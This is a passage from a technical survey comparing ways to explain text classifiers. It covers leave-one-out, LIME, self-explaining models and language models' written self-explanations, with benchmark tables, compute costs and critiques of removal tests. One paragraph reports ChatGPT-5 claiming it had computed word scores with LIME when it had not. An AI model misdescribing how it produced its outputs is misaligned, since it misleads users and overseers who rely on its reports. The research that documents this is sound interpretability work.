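| Scores first | Leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |
| | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
| | ChatGPT's own scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Label first | Leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| | ChatGPT's own scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

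None of the three methods was clearly best, although they often disagreed about which words mattered. The tests may have been unable to separate them, because ChatGPT's stated confidence hardly changed when words were removed. It stayed at 0.9 when the researchers removed "ever" from "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", and fell only to 0.8 when they also removed "greatest". Leave-one-out gave a score of exactly 0 for 82.6 percent of words when ChatGPT scored the words before giving a label, and for 54.5 percent when it gave the label first.

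Another test measured how well each method's scores matched the effect of deleting each word. Leave-one-out should score perfectly, since its scores are those effects, but so many words tied that random tie-breaking brought its result down to about 0. We can therefore learn little from this test about ChatGPT's scores.

ChatGPT's scores were also coarse. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.7 different scores per sentence when it gave the scores first, and 5.7 when it gave the label first. When the prompt included examples with finer scores, ChatGPT copied those scores, so they couldn't describe how it classified the new review. In one case, "great" had a score of 0.825 in an example, and ChatGPT gave it the same score in a new review.

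Asking for an explanation also changed how ChatGPT labelled the sentences. It labelled 92 percent correctly when asked only for a label and a confidence, 88 percent when it gave the label before the scores, and 85 percent when it gave the scores first. These differences amount to only a few sentences, but Huang and colleagues reasonably treat each prompt as a separate model and compare explanations only within the same prompt.

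### Removing the named words and asking again

Madsen and colleagues tested whether a model could still classify a text without the words it had named, which avoided relying on stated confidences. They replaced those words with a redaction marker and asked for the label again with the same prompt, which allowed the answer "unknown". If the model could no longer classify the text, they counted its list of words as faithful. They asked in a new conversation so that the model would not change its answer to fit what it had said earlier.

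The experiments tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on film reviews, reading comprehension and sentence pairs. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave faithful lists of the words it relied on for sentence pairs and a simple artificial reading task, but not for film reviews. Mistral, with only 7 billion parameters, was much better than the others on film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference to the large Llama 2 model, the only one tested this way.

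Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a failed check is weak evidence about what the model can do, because another prompt might have produced a better list. A list can also fail even if the model did use every word on it. If a review contains "brilliant" and "superb" and the model lists only "brilliant", the list fails because "superb" still reveals the sentiment after "brilliant" is redacted. But a model could pass by listing nearly every word, because Madsen and colleagues set no limit on length. They report that models did not redact entire texts in practice.

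Two later comparisons with attributions reached different conclusions. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used sentence pairs from e-SNLI and short biographies of medical workers, which the models had to classify by occupation. Before any further training, masking every word of the sentence pairs changed less than 3 percent of the labels from Mistral and Llama 2. Their labels effectively depended on the instructions alone, so no list of words from the sentences could have scored well.

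Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each task and repeated the test. The table shows how often the label changed when they masked about as many words as people had marked in each text. The attribution methods used attention weights or gradients.

| Words masked | e-SNLI: Mistral | e-SNLI: Llama 2 | e-SNLI: Llama 3 | Biographies: Mistral | Biographies: Llama 2 | Biographies: Llama 3 |
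|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three attribution methods | 52.7% | 61.0% | 56.0% | 20.4% | 19.5% | 15.2% |
| Named by the model (better of two prompts) | 40.3% | 55.0% | 50.7% | 19.5% | 17.7% | 16.1% |
| Marked by people | 49.7% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 21.2% | 24.8% | 24.1% |
| Random words | 32.7% | 45.0% | 36.7% | 9.7% | 8.0% | 6.3% |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attributions are generally more faithful than the words a model names. The table supports this for e-SNLI, but on the biographies the two are within 2 points of each other. For every model and task, the words that people had marked changed the label more often than the words the model named, even though those people were explaining the correct answer and knew nothing about these models.

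Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, found nearly the opposite. The words the models named were overall at least as faithful as those people marked, and more faithful than gradient-based attributions when only the first few tokens were masked. They used newer versions of Llama and Mistral, as well as Gemma 3 and Qwen3, without fine-tuning. The texts were film reviews and long news articles that might contain signs of forced labour. They masked tokens step by step and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative, rather than counting changed labels.

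The attribution methods did badly partly because they scored the whole prompt. Many of their top-ranked tokens were formatting, such as the marker for the start of the text, or publishers' names such as "Reuters". The model may well need a start marker to work properly, but the marker isn't evidence of forced labour. The models, by contrast, were asked to choose words from the article itself.

The test also gave the named words an advantage. A model's list has no order, so Brandl and Eberle searched it for the tokens whose masking lowered the probability most and masked those first. For the attributions, they masked tokens in the order the attributions ranked them. When the named words were masked in random order, the effect was much smaller. The lists therefore contained some influential words, but the search identified which ones they were. The comparison with people is fairer, because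 the words people marked were ordered by the same kind of search.

The fine-tuned test is better evidence for choosing between named words and attributions, because it masked similar numbers of words and used each method's own choices. However, it involved small models from 2023 and 2024, and neither study included leave-one-out.

### Training a model on its own removal tests

If ordinary training doesn't reward a model for naming the words it relied on, researchers can add training that does. This requires examples of correct explanations, which people can't write because they don't know which words those are. Leave-one-out attribution can provide approximately correct examples.

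Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with Tulu-2, a chat model built on Llama 2, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were the sentiment of tweets, the relation between two sentences, and news topics. They built each training example as follows:

1. The model classifies a text.
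2. The researchers score every word with leave-one-out, putting a redaction marker in its place.
3. The word with the highest score becomes the correct answer to the question "which word was most important?"

The model then trained on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 from its original training data to preserve its other skills. It learned only from the explanation part of each example, so the training did not directly teach it to classify differently. Trained explainers that output scores learn from leave-one-out in a similar way, but here the same model classifies the text and names the word.

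The researchers tested the models on about 5,000 new texts per task. They counted a named word as faithful if redacting it changed the model's label.

| Model | Training | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 7B | None | 12.0% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| | Correct labels | 12.6% | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| | One-word explanations | 30.0% | 45.7% | 19.9% |
| Tulu-2 13B | None | 14.0% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
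| | Correct labels | 14.1% | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| | One-word explanations | 25.5% | 29.9% | 28.1% |

The gains came from training on the explanations, since training on correct labels instead did little or made the named words less faithful. Two other kinds of explanation had the model copy the text with the most important word redacted, or change a word to reverse its own label. Across all three kinds, both sizes and the three tasks, training helped in 15 of 18 cases.

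Redacting one word often can't change a label, however well the model chooses the word. On a sample of training tweets, redacting the word that leave-one-out picked changed the smaller original model's label 34.2 percent of the time and the larger one's 30.4 percent of the time. With two classes, if redacting any single word would change the label, redacting the top-scoring word must change it too, because that leaves the original label with the lowest probability. So the trained models' faithful share of 30 percent was probably close to the highest that one-word explanations could achieve on tweets.

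The training also reduced accuracy on news topics, from 75.0 to 53.2 percent in the smaller model that had learned to name words and from 81.5 to 59.7 percent in the larger one. These are large losses for anyone who wants an explanation of a useful classifier, although Doi and colleagues say they saw no significant drop.

### How far the training carries over

Doi and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned anything beyond their exact training task. When the models could name any number of words for a tweet, the smaller model's lists were faithful 45.1 percent of the time, up from 21.6 percent, and the larger model's 43.5 percent, up from 23.4 percent. The improvement also held for lists of the same length, so it didn't come only from naming more words. It did not hold consistently for the other two kinds of explanation.

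Training the larger model to name words in tweets raised its faithfulness by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news topics, tasks it had not been trained to explain. On tweets, it also got better at redacting words and at rewriting the text to reverse its own label, which involves adding new words rather than pointing to existing ones.

This suggests that the model learned something fairly general, but it might instead have learned a simple habit, such as always naming emotional words. To check, Doi and colleagues listed the words that appeared most often in faithful explanations. On tweets these included "not", "hate" and "love", while on news topics the same model named "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks". The model had clearly not memorised one list. But a person would probably have picked the same words, so the model may have learned what usually matters in each task rather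 than anything about its own behaviour.

The training examples also have the same flaws as leave-one-out. In the invented review, every word except "dull" ties for the highest score, 0, so an example built from it might teach the model that "cast" was the most important word. A real network would rarely produce exact ties, but tiny differences in score could determine the top word almost as arbitrarily.

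### Matching an explanation in prose to an attribution

Most chatbot explanations are sentences rather than single words, so there is no list of words to redact. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used attributions to compare a model's answer with its explanation. They asked two Llama models multiple-choice questions and computed how much each word of the question contributed to the probability of the chosen answer, then did the same for the probability of the written explanation. If the two attributions rank the words similarly, the answer and the explanation depended on similar parts of the question.

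In one example, the smaller model chose the answer "windy" for a question about sails. In the better explanation, which described wind filling the sails, "sails" and "windy" were again influential. In the worse one, the emphasis moved to calm seas.

For each question, Admoni and colleagues sampled five explanations and scored each by how well the two rankings agreed, from −100 for opposite orders to 100 for identical ones. They then trained the model on pairs of the best and worst explanations to make it more likely to write high-scoring ones. With LIME as the attribution method, this raised the larger model's average score on commonsense questions from 18.2 to 20.6. Training on only the best explanations lowered it to 10.7.

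The improvement is small and depends heavily on how the researchers computed the attributions. Gains with LIME carried over to other sets of questions but mostly not to Integrated Gradients, and training with Integrated Gradients mostly failed to improve agreement under LIME. The two methods picked the same best explanation out of five only about 20 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. A model trained to agree with one method may therefore show no improvement when measured with another.

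A word can also influence an explanation without appearing in it. Suppose a model rejects a résumé because it contains "Woman's Chess Club" and then writes that the applicant lacks relevant experience. The word "Woman" might strongly influence both the rejection and the made-up reason, so the explanation would get a good score even though it never includes the word.

### Predicting what would change without a hint

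In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked for an explanation that is easier to check. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from a standard exam-style benchmark and added a hint such as "The answer is B", with the letter chosen at random. They then applied leave-one-out to the whole hint sentence by recording the model's answers with and without it.

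They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on about 12,600 examples. The copy was given the question with the hint and had to predict how the original model's answer would change if the hint were removed. For instance, if the original answered B with the hint and C without it, the correct reply was that the answer would change to C. For comparison, they gave Llama-3.1-8B the same training.

| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Completely right | Right about the answer without the hint |
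|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 71.6% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 35.3% |

A reply was fully correct only if it stated both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be. Without training, Qwen predicted only 8.6 percent of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although the answer did change in two thirds of the test cases. The ability to describe the hint's effect therefore came almost entirely from the training, and the untrained model's denials were very weak evidence that the hint had no effect.

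### Does a model know itself better than another model can?

More broadly, Li and colleagues ask whether a model has privileged access to itself, meaning that it can learn to explain its own workings more accurately than another model can. Other researchers suspect that models learn only outward patterns in behaviour, which any capable model could learn equally well.

The trained copy's lead of 25 points over Llama is evidence for privileged access, but Qwen might just be better at this kind of task. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Llama as the model to be explained. Llama was completely right about itself 63.8 percent of the time, while Qwen was completely right about Llama 56.7 percent of the time. Each model was better than the other at explaining itself, though Llama's lead was only 7.1 points. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had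 to use a different hint for Llama, one about the answer to a previous, unrelated question.

These results could arise because a copy of Qwen has the same knowledge as Qwen and tends to make the same mistakes. To predict what Qwen would answer without the hint, the copy can mostly just answer the question without the hint, while Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong, and how. This would still count as privileged access under Li and colleagues' definition, but it wouldn't require any insight into how Qwen produced its original answer.

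Another of their experiments suggests that a model can explain a second model with similar internals nearly as well as the second model can explain itself. They trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Its close relative Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B, with scores of 77.0 and 76.2 out of 100 for matching the reference descriptions. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 74.1 at best, even after the researchers had trained a component to translate between its internal representations and those of Llama-3.1-8B.

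The explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the model it explains, so it differs from the original, which stayed fixed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. For a user who wants to understand the original, this matters less than whether the predictions are right. But if the user also takes answers from the copy, the 83.4 percent figure no longer applies, because the copy was never trained to predict its own answers.

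The experiment on hints is also much narrower than an ordinary request for an explanation. It tested each model on one kind of hint in multiple-choice questions, and the prompt already said which part of the text to imagine removing. It did not test whether the explainer could find the influential words in a review, or whether two words could stand in for each other. A user who already suspects the hint can remove it and run the original model again, which takes no more computation than asking the explainer and shows how the model actually answers without it. Li and colleagues advise checking such descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

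## Cost, form and scores of the two approaches on the same data

The choice between these methods often depends first on the kind of explanation a user needs. A lender that must give reasons for refusing a loan needs to know which words counted against the applicant, and a list of selected words doesn't show that. A company that rents its classifier needs a method that works without retraining.

### What each method produces

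| Method | Scores or selection | Classes covered | Shape | Works on an existing classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | A signed score for every token | Every class, from the same passes | Often scattered words | Yes, even through an interface, if it returns probabilities |
| Select-then-predict | Each token kept or dropped | Usually one rationale for all classes | Scattered words or spans, depending on the training penalties | No |
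| Same-pass scoring (rationalized transformer predictor) | A score from 0 to 1 for every token | A separate mask for each class | Mostly spans, because neighbouring words share scores | No |
| Written self-explanation | Whatever the prompt requests | Usually the predicted class | Words, phrases or prose | Yes, even through an interface, but only if the classifier is a language model that writes text |

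If an interface returns only labels, leave-one-out can show only which deletions change the label. In the invented review "brilliant cast, superb script, dull ending", no single deletion changes it, so the user would learn very little. A trained explainer is the only fast method that leaves an existing classifier unchanged.

Unbroken spans are easier to read than scattered words. Jain and colleagues asked people to rate the readability of extracts from long film reviews on a five-point scale. Extracts from the original select-then-predict design averaged 4.17 when they were unbroken spans and 2.90 when they were scattered words.

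The form of a written explanation is harder to control. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for a label followed by a rationale. The model usually kept to the format but sometimes added extra text. The paper set no limit on the rationale's length because language models are bad at counting. Without a limit, these rationales are hard to compare with others of a fixed length.

The scores can also depend on the prompt. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, described the same thing, and to score the parts of the records that mattered. Rankings from three styles of prompt often correlated with each other at only 0 to 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and at about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Scores for whole fields, such as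 a camera's model name, often barely correlated with the same LLM's scores for the words in those fields.

When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 how it had computed its scores, it usually described LIME in mathematical detail, although it hadn't run LIME. In several answers, it said that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders" or came from a simple rule.

### The cost of one explanation

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the common estimate that a network with P parameters needs about 2 × P × T arithmetic operations to process T tokens. A BERT model with 110 million parameters therefore needs about 66 billion operations to classify a 300-token text.

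Leave-one-out runs the model once on all 300 tokens and 300 times on 299 tokens. That is 300 + 300 × 299 = 90,000 tokens, or about 20 trillion operations. For a text of n tokens, the model processes n² tokens in total, so a text twice as long takes four times as much computation. The 301 passes don't depend on each other, so a computer can process 64 at a time and finish in five batches, which takes less time but the same number of operations.

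The table compares the methods on the same text. The settings for LIME and Shapley sampling are the ones that Brinner and Zarrieß used.

| Method | Forward passes for a prediction and its explanation |
|---|---|
| Classifier without an explanation | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 301 |
| LIME with 50 altered copies | 51 |
| Shapley sampling with 25 word orders | about 7,500 |
| Select-then-predict | 2 (one for each network) |
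| Same-pass scoring | 1 |
| Written self-explanation | 1, plus a short step for each generated token |

Select-then-predict models can need even less computation than two passes. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* splits a single BERT model, using the first seven of its twelve layers to select words and the other five to classify them. This split may weaken the guarantee that the prediction uses only the selected words. If the later layers receive vectors from the earlier ones, as some of the paper's formulas suggest, a selected word's vector can contain information about the dropped words.

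A language model uses about as much computation to write a token as to read one. A list of a few words might take 20 tokens, which adds 7 percent to the computation needed to read the review. A score for every word might take 1,500 tokens, and writing them would take five times as much computation as reading the review. The model must also write tokens one after another, so batching can't shorten the wait for a single explanation.

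The model's size often affects the amount of computation more than the method does. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 4.8 trillion operations to process the 300 tokens, about a quarter of the total for leave-one-out on BERT. Generating 1,500 tokens of scores as well brings the larger model's total to about 29 trillion, more than leave-one-out on BERT.

Measurements also show that replacing each token in turn takes more computation on longer texts. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), this method took about 12 times as much computation as a simple gradient method on a BERT classifier for tweets and sentence pairs, and about 120 times as much for film reviews averaging 835 tokens. On the reviews, LIME took 6 times as much computation as replacing each token, and Shapley sampling took 37 times as much. The best gradient methods still did better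 than these methods on the reviews, based on an average of the study's measures, which included faithfulness and agreement with people.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper on language models

A language model that processes text from left to right can reuse its internal results for everything before the deleted word. For a 300-token text, this reduces the number of tokens processed from 90,000 to 45,150 without changing the scores. BERT can't do this because its internal results for each word also depend on the words after it.

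Liu, Kandpal and Raffel reduce the computation further by deleting large pieces of text first. Suppose a text has ten sentences of 30 tokens each. Deleting each sentence in turn requires the model to process 3,000 tokens. If the user then keeps only the two highest-scoring sentences and deletes their tokens one by one, the model processes another 3,600. The total of 6,600 is about 7 percent of the 90,000 tokens it would process if every token in the full text were deleted one by one.

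In their tests on questions about documents, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so this shortcut lost little. The shortcut could still discard both "brilliant" and "superb" if they were in different sentences.

They also compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family, such as one with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Combining these shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, but the smaller model's scores only estimate how deletion would affect the larger model.

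Written explanations can also narrow the search. Teofili and colleagues collect scores from three prompts, keep the words or fields that most often rank highly, and run a post-hoc method on those alone. They measured how quickly performance fell as they removed the top-ranked words or fields, using a score where lower is better. Written explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, while the post-hoc methods and the combined method stayed below 0.1. (The post-hoc methods were a version of LIME and one that copies in values from other records, so this wasn't a test of leave-one-out.)

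The combined method used far fewer tokens than the full post-hoc methods, by a factor of up to 10 according to the paper's abstract and 10 to 100 according to its results section. This makes it a good way to save money on routine cases, but it is less suitable for an audit. For example, if "Woman" appears in none of the three answers from a model that screens résumés, the search may never test that word.

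### When retraining pays for itself

A self-explaining model needs less computation for each explanation but more for training. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice as much as the forward pass. The rationalized transformer predictor also classifies two altered texts at each step, so a step may take as much computation as nine forward passes. It needs more rounds of training too, because the masks take longer to learn than the classification.

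Suppose a company already has a classifier and 10,000 labelled texts of 300 tokens. Training a same-pass model for ten rounds would take up to 10,000 × 10 × 9 = 900,000 forward passes. Leave-one-out adds 300 passes to each explained text, so the new model would use fewer passes overall after about 3,000 explanations. For texts of 20 tokens, it would take 45,000 explanations to reach that point.

Training a select-then-predict model involves two networks and takes about six passes per step, or 600,000 in total. But the original design also needs an extensive search for good settings. Trying 20 of them would take 12 million passes, and the model would have to explain about 40,000 texts to save that many passes compared with leave-one-out attribution.

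FRESH avoids most of this search, but the computation it needs for each new text depends on how it scores words. With attention weights, it runs each of its two classifiers once. With leave-one-out scores, it would need 302 passes, so it would save no computation. Training a separate network to pick the words avoids these repeated passes.

Both approaches need little compute with a model the size of BERT. On a chip that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, leave-one-out on a 300-token text takes 0.2 seconds, and the 900,000 training passes take about 10 minutes. Staff time will probably cost more than the compute for either. With an 8-billion-parameter model, leave-one-out takes about 14 seconds, or 7 if it reuses earlier results, and the training takes 12 hours.

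### Accuracy lost by self-explaining models

Leave-one-out can't lower a classifier's accuracy, but a self-explaining model may make more mistakes, including on texts for which nobody wants an explanation.

In Jain and colleagues' comparison, the original design lost 2 to 20 points of F1 and FRESH lost 1 to 9. HardKuma did worse than both, with F1 falling from 0.90 to 0.60 on film review sentences and from 0.68 to 0.44 on reading comprehension.

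Some tasks need so few words that selecting them doesn't lower the score. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), a FRESH classifier reached an F1 of 97.1 on Yelp reviews, compared with 96.9 for the full text. Keeping more words doesn't reliably improve the score. The split BERT model correctly predicted the palate rating for 92.6 percent of beer reviews when it kept a tenth of the text, and for 90.1 percent when it kept three tenths.

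A modest loss of accuracy can outweigh the computation that a self-explaining model saves. If the model is 3.5 percentage points less accurate, it makes 350 more mistakes on 10,000 texts, while running leave-one-out on BERT for all 10,000 would take about half an hour on the same chip.

### A benchmark with reviews and abstracts

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* compares both approaches on two datasets. One has 2,000 film reviews labeled positive or negative. The other has 954 titles and abstracts of papers on invasion biology, the study of species that spread outside their native range. Each abstract addresses one or more of ten hypotheses, and people had marked the evidence in 750 of them.

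Brinner and Zarrieß used BERT for the reviews and a version trained on biomedical text for the abstracts. They averaged sufficiency and comprehensiveness over 19 cutoffs, from the top 5 to the top 95 percent of tokens, and used the probability of the correct class rather than the predicted class.

Word overlap compares the tokens people marked in a text with the same number of top-ranked tokens from each method. An overlap of 0.377 means that people had marked 37.7 percent of those top-ranked tokens. Span overlap uses the same selection but compares unbroken stretches of text.

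These are the results for film reviews.

| Method | Classification F1 | Word overlap | Span overlap | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.227 | 0.238 |
| Trained on human marks | 0.980 | 0.626 | 0.169 | 0.001 | 0.638 |
| Occlusion | 0.965 | 0.377 | 0.079 | −0.021 | 0.569 |
| LIME | 0.965 | 0.369 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.603 |
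| Integrated Gradients | 0.965 | 0.371 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.484 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.965 | 0.426 | 0.020 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
| MaRC | 0.965 | 0.423 | 0.118 | 0.036 | 0.478 |
| Explainer trained on MaRC | 0.965 | 0.534 | 0.104 | −0.016 | 0.652 |
| Two-player (original select-then-predict) | 0.930 | 0.508 | 0.066 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| Three-player (with complement predictor) | 0.955 | 0.465 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
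| Class-wise selection | – | 0.376 | 0.013 | – | – |
| A2R | 0.955 | 0.486 | 0.046 | 0.109 | 0.320 |
| A2R with added noise | 0.950 | 0.492 | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.338 |
| Rationalized transformer predictor | 0.975 | 0.544 | 0.195 | −0.029 | 0.851 |

And these are the results for abstracts.

| Method | Classification F1 | Word overlap | Span overlap | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
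|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 0.222 | 0.003 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| Trained on human marks | 0.730 | 0.509 | 0.257 | 0.005 | 0.396 |
| Occlusion | 0.776 | 0.294 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.776 | 0.273 | 0.007 | 0.097 | 0.406 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.776 | 0.318 | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.538 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.776 | 0.320 | 0.009 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
| MaRC | 0.776 | 0.351 | 0.178 | 0.040 | 0.459 |
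| Explainer trained on MaRC | 0.776 | 0.402 | 0.131 | 0.044 | 0.503 |
| Two-player | 0.753 | 0.270 | 0.007 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| Three-player | 0.703 | 0.286 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.472 |
| Class-wise selection | – | 0.280 | 0.133 | – | – |
| A2R | 0.654 | 0.264 | 0.008 | 0.128 | 0.338 |
| A2R with added noise | 0.618 | 0.249 | 0.005 | 0.211 | 0.408 |
| Rationalized transformer predictor | 0.777 | 0.416 | 0.194 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

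The older select-then-predict models lost up to 3.5 points of classification F1 on reviews, or about seven of the roughly 200 test reviews. On the harder abstracts, they lost 2 to 16 points. The rationalized transformer predictor lost nothing, as expected of a model that classifies the full text. Its small leads probably come from variation between training runs, which is how Brinner and Zarrieß explain them.

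### Comparing methods on one classifier

The six rows from occlusion to the explainer trained on MaRC are the easiest to compare because they all explain the same standard classifier. Shapley sampling beat occlusion on comprehensiveness by 0.258 on reviews and 0.235 on abstracts. Delaunay found a difference in the same direction for newer models, but Shapley sampling takes about 25 times as many passes as single-token deletion.

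The occlusion row comes from masking five neighbouring tokens at a time, so it isn't quite leave-one-out. Brinner and Zarrieß chose this to improve span overlap. Masking five tokens can detect nearby words that stand in for each other, but it also assigns importance to neighbours that don't matter. The benchmark doesn't show which effect was stronger.

The explainer trained on MaRC did better than MaRC on word overlap and comprehensiveness in both datasets. It is also much faster to run, since Brinner and Zarrieß report that MaRC can take two to three minutes per text. It looks like the most practical of the fast options for someone who can't replace a classifier but can train a second network.

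### Comparing occlusion with self-explaining models

On reviews, all four of the older select-then-predict models with a full set of scores agreed better with human marks than occlusion did, but had much lower comprehensiveness. On abstracts, the two-player and three-player models had slightly lower word overlap than occlusion and higher comprehensiveness. The results on abstracts therefore don't support the conclusion that select-then-predict models produce plausible but unfaithful explanations.

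The comparison is also difficult because each self-explaining model is a different classifier. Suppose two classifiers both rely most on "superb". Removing it lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.30 in the first, but only to 0.75 in the second, because the second makes better use of the remaining words. An explanation that ranks "superb" first is equally correct for both, yet its comprehensiveness is 0.65 for the first classifier and 0.20 for the second.

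This could explain why the two-player model's 0.210 on reviews is lower than the 0.238 for random scores. The random scores were presumably evaluated on the standard classifier, so the comparison doesn't show that the two-player model's selections are worse than random for its own predictor. A random baseline for each classifier would have shown whether they are.

In their 2023 paper on MaRC, Brinner and Zarrieß gave two reasons for leaving select-then-predict models out of a similar benchmark. Such models don't explain an existing classifier, so the faithfulness measures don't apply, and they usually make yes-or-no selections, which can't be ranked. The later benchmark includes them anyway, with its own BERT versions of the two-player, three-player and class-wise designs.

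The rationalized transformer predictor had the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets, at 0.851 and 0.697. Since its training losses closely resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, a high score mainly shows that the training worked on new texts. Running occlusion and Shapley sampling on the same model would test whether its masks are better than post-hoc explanations, but the paper reports those methods only for the standard classifier. The predictor's sufficiency on abstracts was 0.088, slightly worse than occlusion's 0.078. Brinner and Zarrieß note that a few informative words scattered across a text score well on sufficiency, while their model favours longer spans.

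After each training round, Brinner and Zarrieß checked how well a model's rationales matched human marks on separate validation texts. They used this match, together with classification performance, to choose which version of the model to test. The standard classifier produces no rationales, so occlusion presumably did not benefit from this kind of selection. That difference may explain some of the self-explaining models' lead in word overlap on reviews.

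The paper's overall score adds two measures of agreement with people to comprehensiveness and subtracts sufficiency. A method can therefore make up for unfaithful explanations by highlighting the words that people expect, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more faithful explanations. On reviews, the rationalized transformer predictor scores 1.549, Shapley sampling 1.328, occlusion 1.108 and the two-player model 0.796.

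Scores for a single method can vary a lot between benchmarks. On the same film reviews, occlusion had a comprehensiveness of 0.415 in the 2023 benchmark and 0.569 in the later one, while Shapley sampling had 0.728 and 0.827. Both benchmarks used BERT and five-token occlusion, but probably used separately trained classifiers. Occlusion's two scores differ by 0.154, which is more than the 0.120 by which the three-player model beat occlusion on abstracts.

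## How far tests of faithfulness can be trusted

Nearly all the faithfulness scores in these comparisons come from removal tests, which take some words out of a text and measure how the model's output changes. Leave-one-out produces its explanations in the same way, and several self-explaining models are trained with losses that closely resemble the tests, so a good score may mean only that a method does what it was designed to do.

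### When the test repeats the method

The clearest case is a criterion called explanation infidelity. It treats the sum of the deleted words' scores as a forecast of how far the output will fall, and averages the squared error of that forecast:

infidelity = average of (forecast change − observed change)²

If the test deletes one word at a time, leave-one-out gets a perfect score of 0 (lower is better) on every text and every classifier, because its scores are the same changes in the classifier's output that the test measures. This includes the invented review "brilliant cast, superb script, dull ending", where leave-one-out gives no credit to either "brilliant" or "superb".

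Deleting more words reverses the ranking:

| Deletions in the test | Infidelity of leave-one-out | Infidelity of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 0 | 0.013 |
| Each word with a probability of one half | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In the second row, leave-one-out is wrong only when "brilliant" and "superb" both disappear, which happens a quarter of the time. Its forecast is then off by 0.4, which gives an average squared error of 0.16/4 = 0.04. The Shapley values are wrong whenever exactly one of the two words disappears, which is half the time, but only by 0.2, so the average is 0.04/2 = 0.02. (Pham and colleagues found a similar bias toward methods that remove words in the same way as the test.)

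Select-then-predict models have an advantage on sufficiency, because their predictors have learned to classify from selected words alone. Their score also depends on whether the experimenter runs the selector again on the words it kept. For example, the encoding selector keeps "cast" in "brilliant cast, long ending" to signal a positive review. If we pass "cast" straight to the predictor, the probability of "positive" stays at 1, so sufficiency is a perfect 0. If we pass it to the whole model instead, the input contains no word of praise, so the selector would keep "ending". That word is missing too, so it keeps nothing, the probability falls to 0.5, and sufficiency is a poor 0.5.

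Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) note in *Normalized AOPC* that some critics regard removal tests as attribution methods themselves, so a high score may only show that two methods are alike. This criticism is hard to answer if comprehensiveness is supposed to define faithfulness, because we could then try every set of words, report the one with the highest comprehensiveness, and never need another method.

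These tests are only partly circular. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time, so a test that deletes a fifth of the text can still expose its errors, and a model trained to give sufficient rationales can still fail to give them on new texts. But the tests can't fairly compare a method that was trained on something like the test with one that wasn't.

### Criteria that reverse each other's rankings

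Even without any circularity, two removal tests can disagree about the same pair of explanations. Here are two rationales of equal length for the invented review:

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {brilliant, superb, dull} | 0 | 0.2 |
| {brilliant, cast, script} | −0.2 | 0 |

The first explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. The second scores better on sufficiency, although it includes two words that the classifier ignores and omits two that it uses. Sufficiency doesn't penalise an explanation for including ignored words, but it does penalise one for including "dull".

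Shanklin and colleagues use one invented classifier with four features to prove that such reversals are possible among three common criteria. The table shows their example with outputs scaled to probabilities. The full input scores 1, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness are computed using each attribution's top two features.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
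|---|---|---|---|---|
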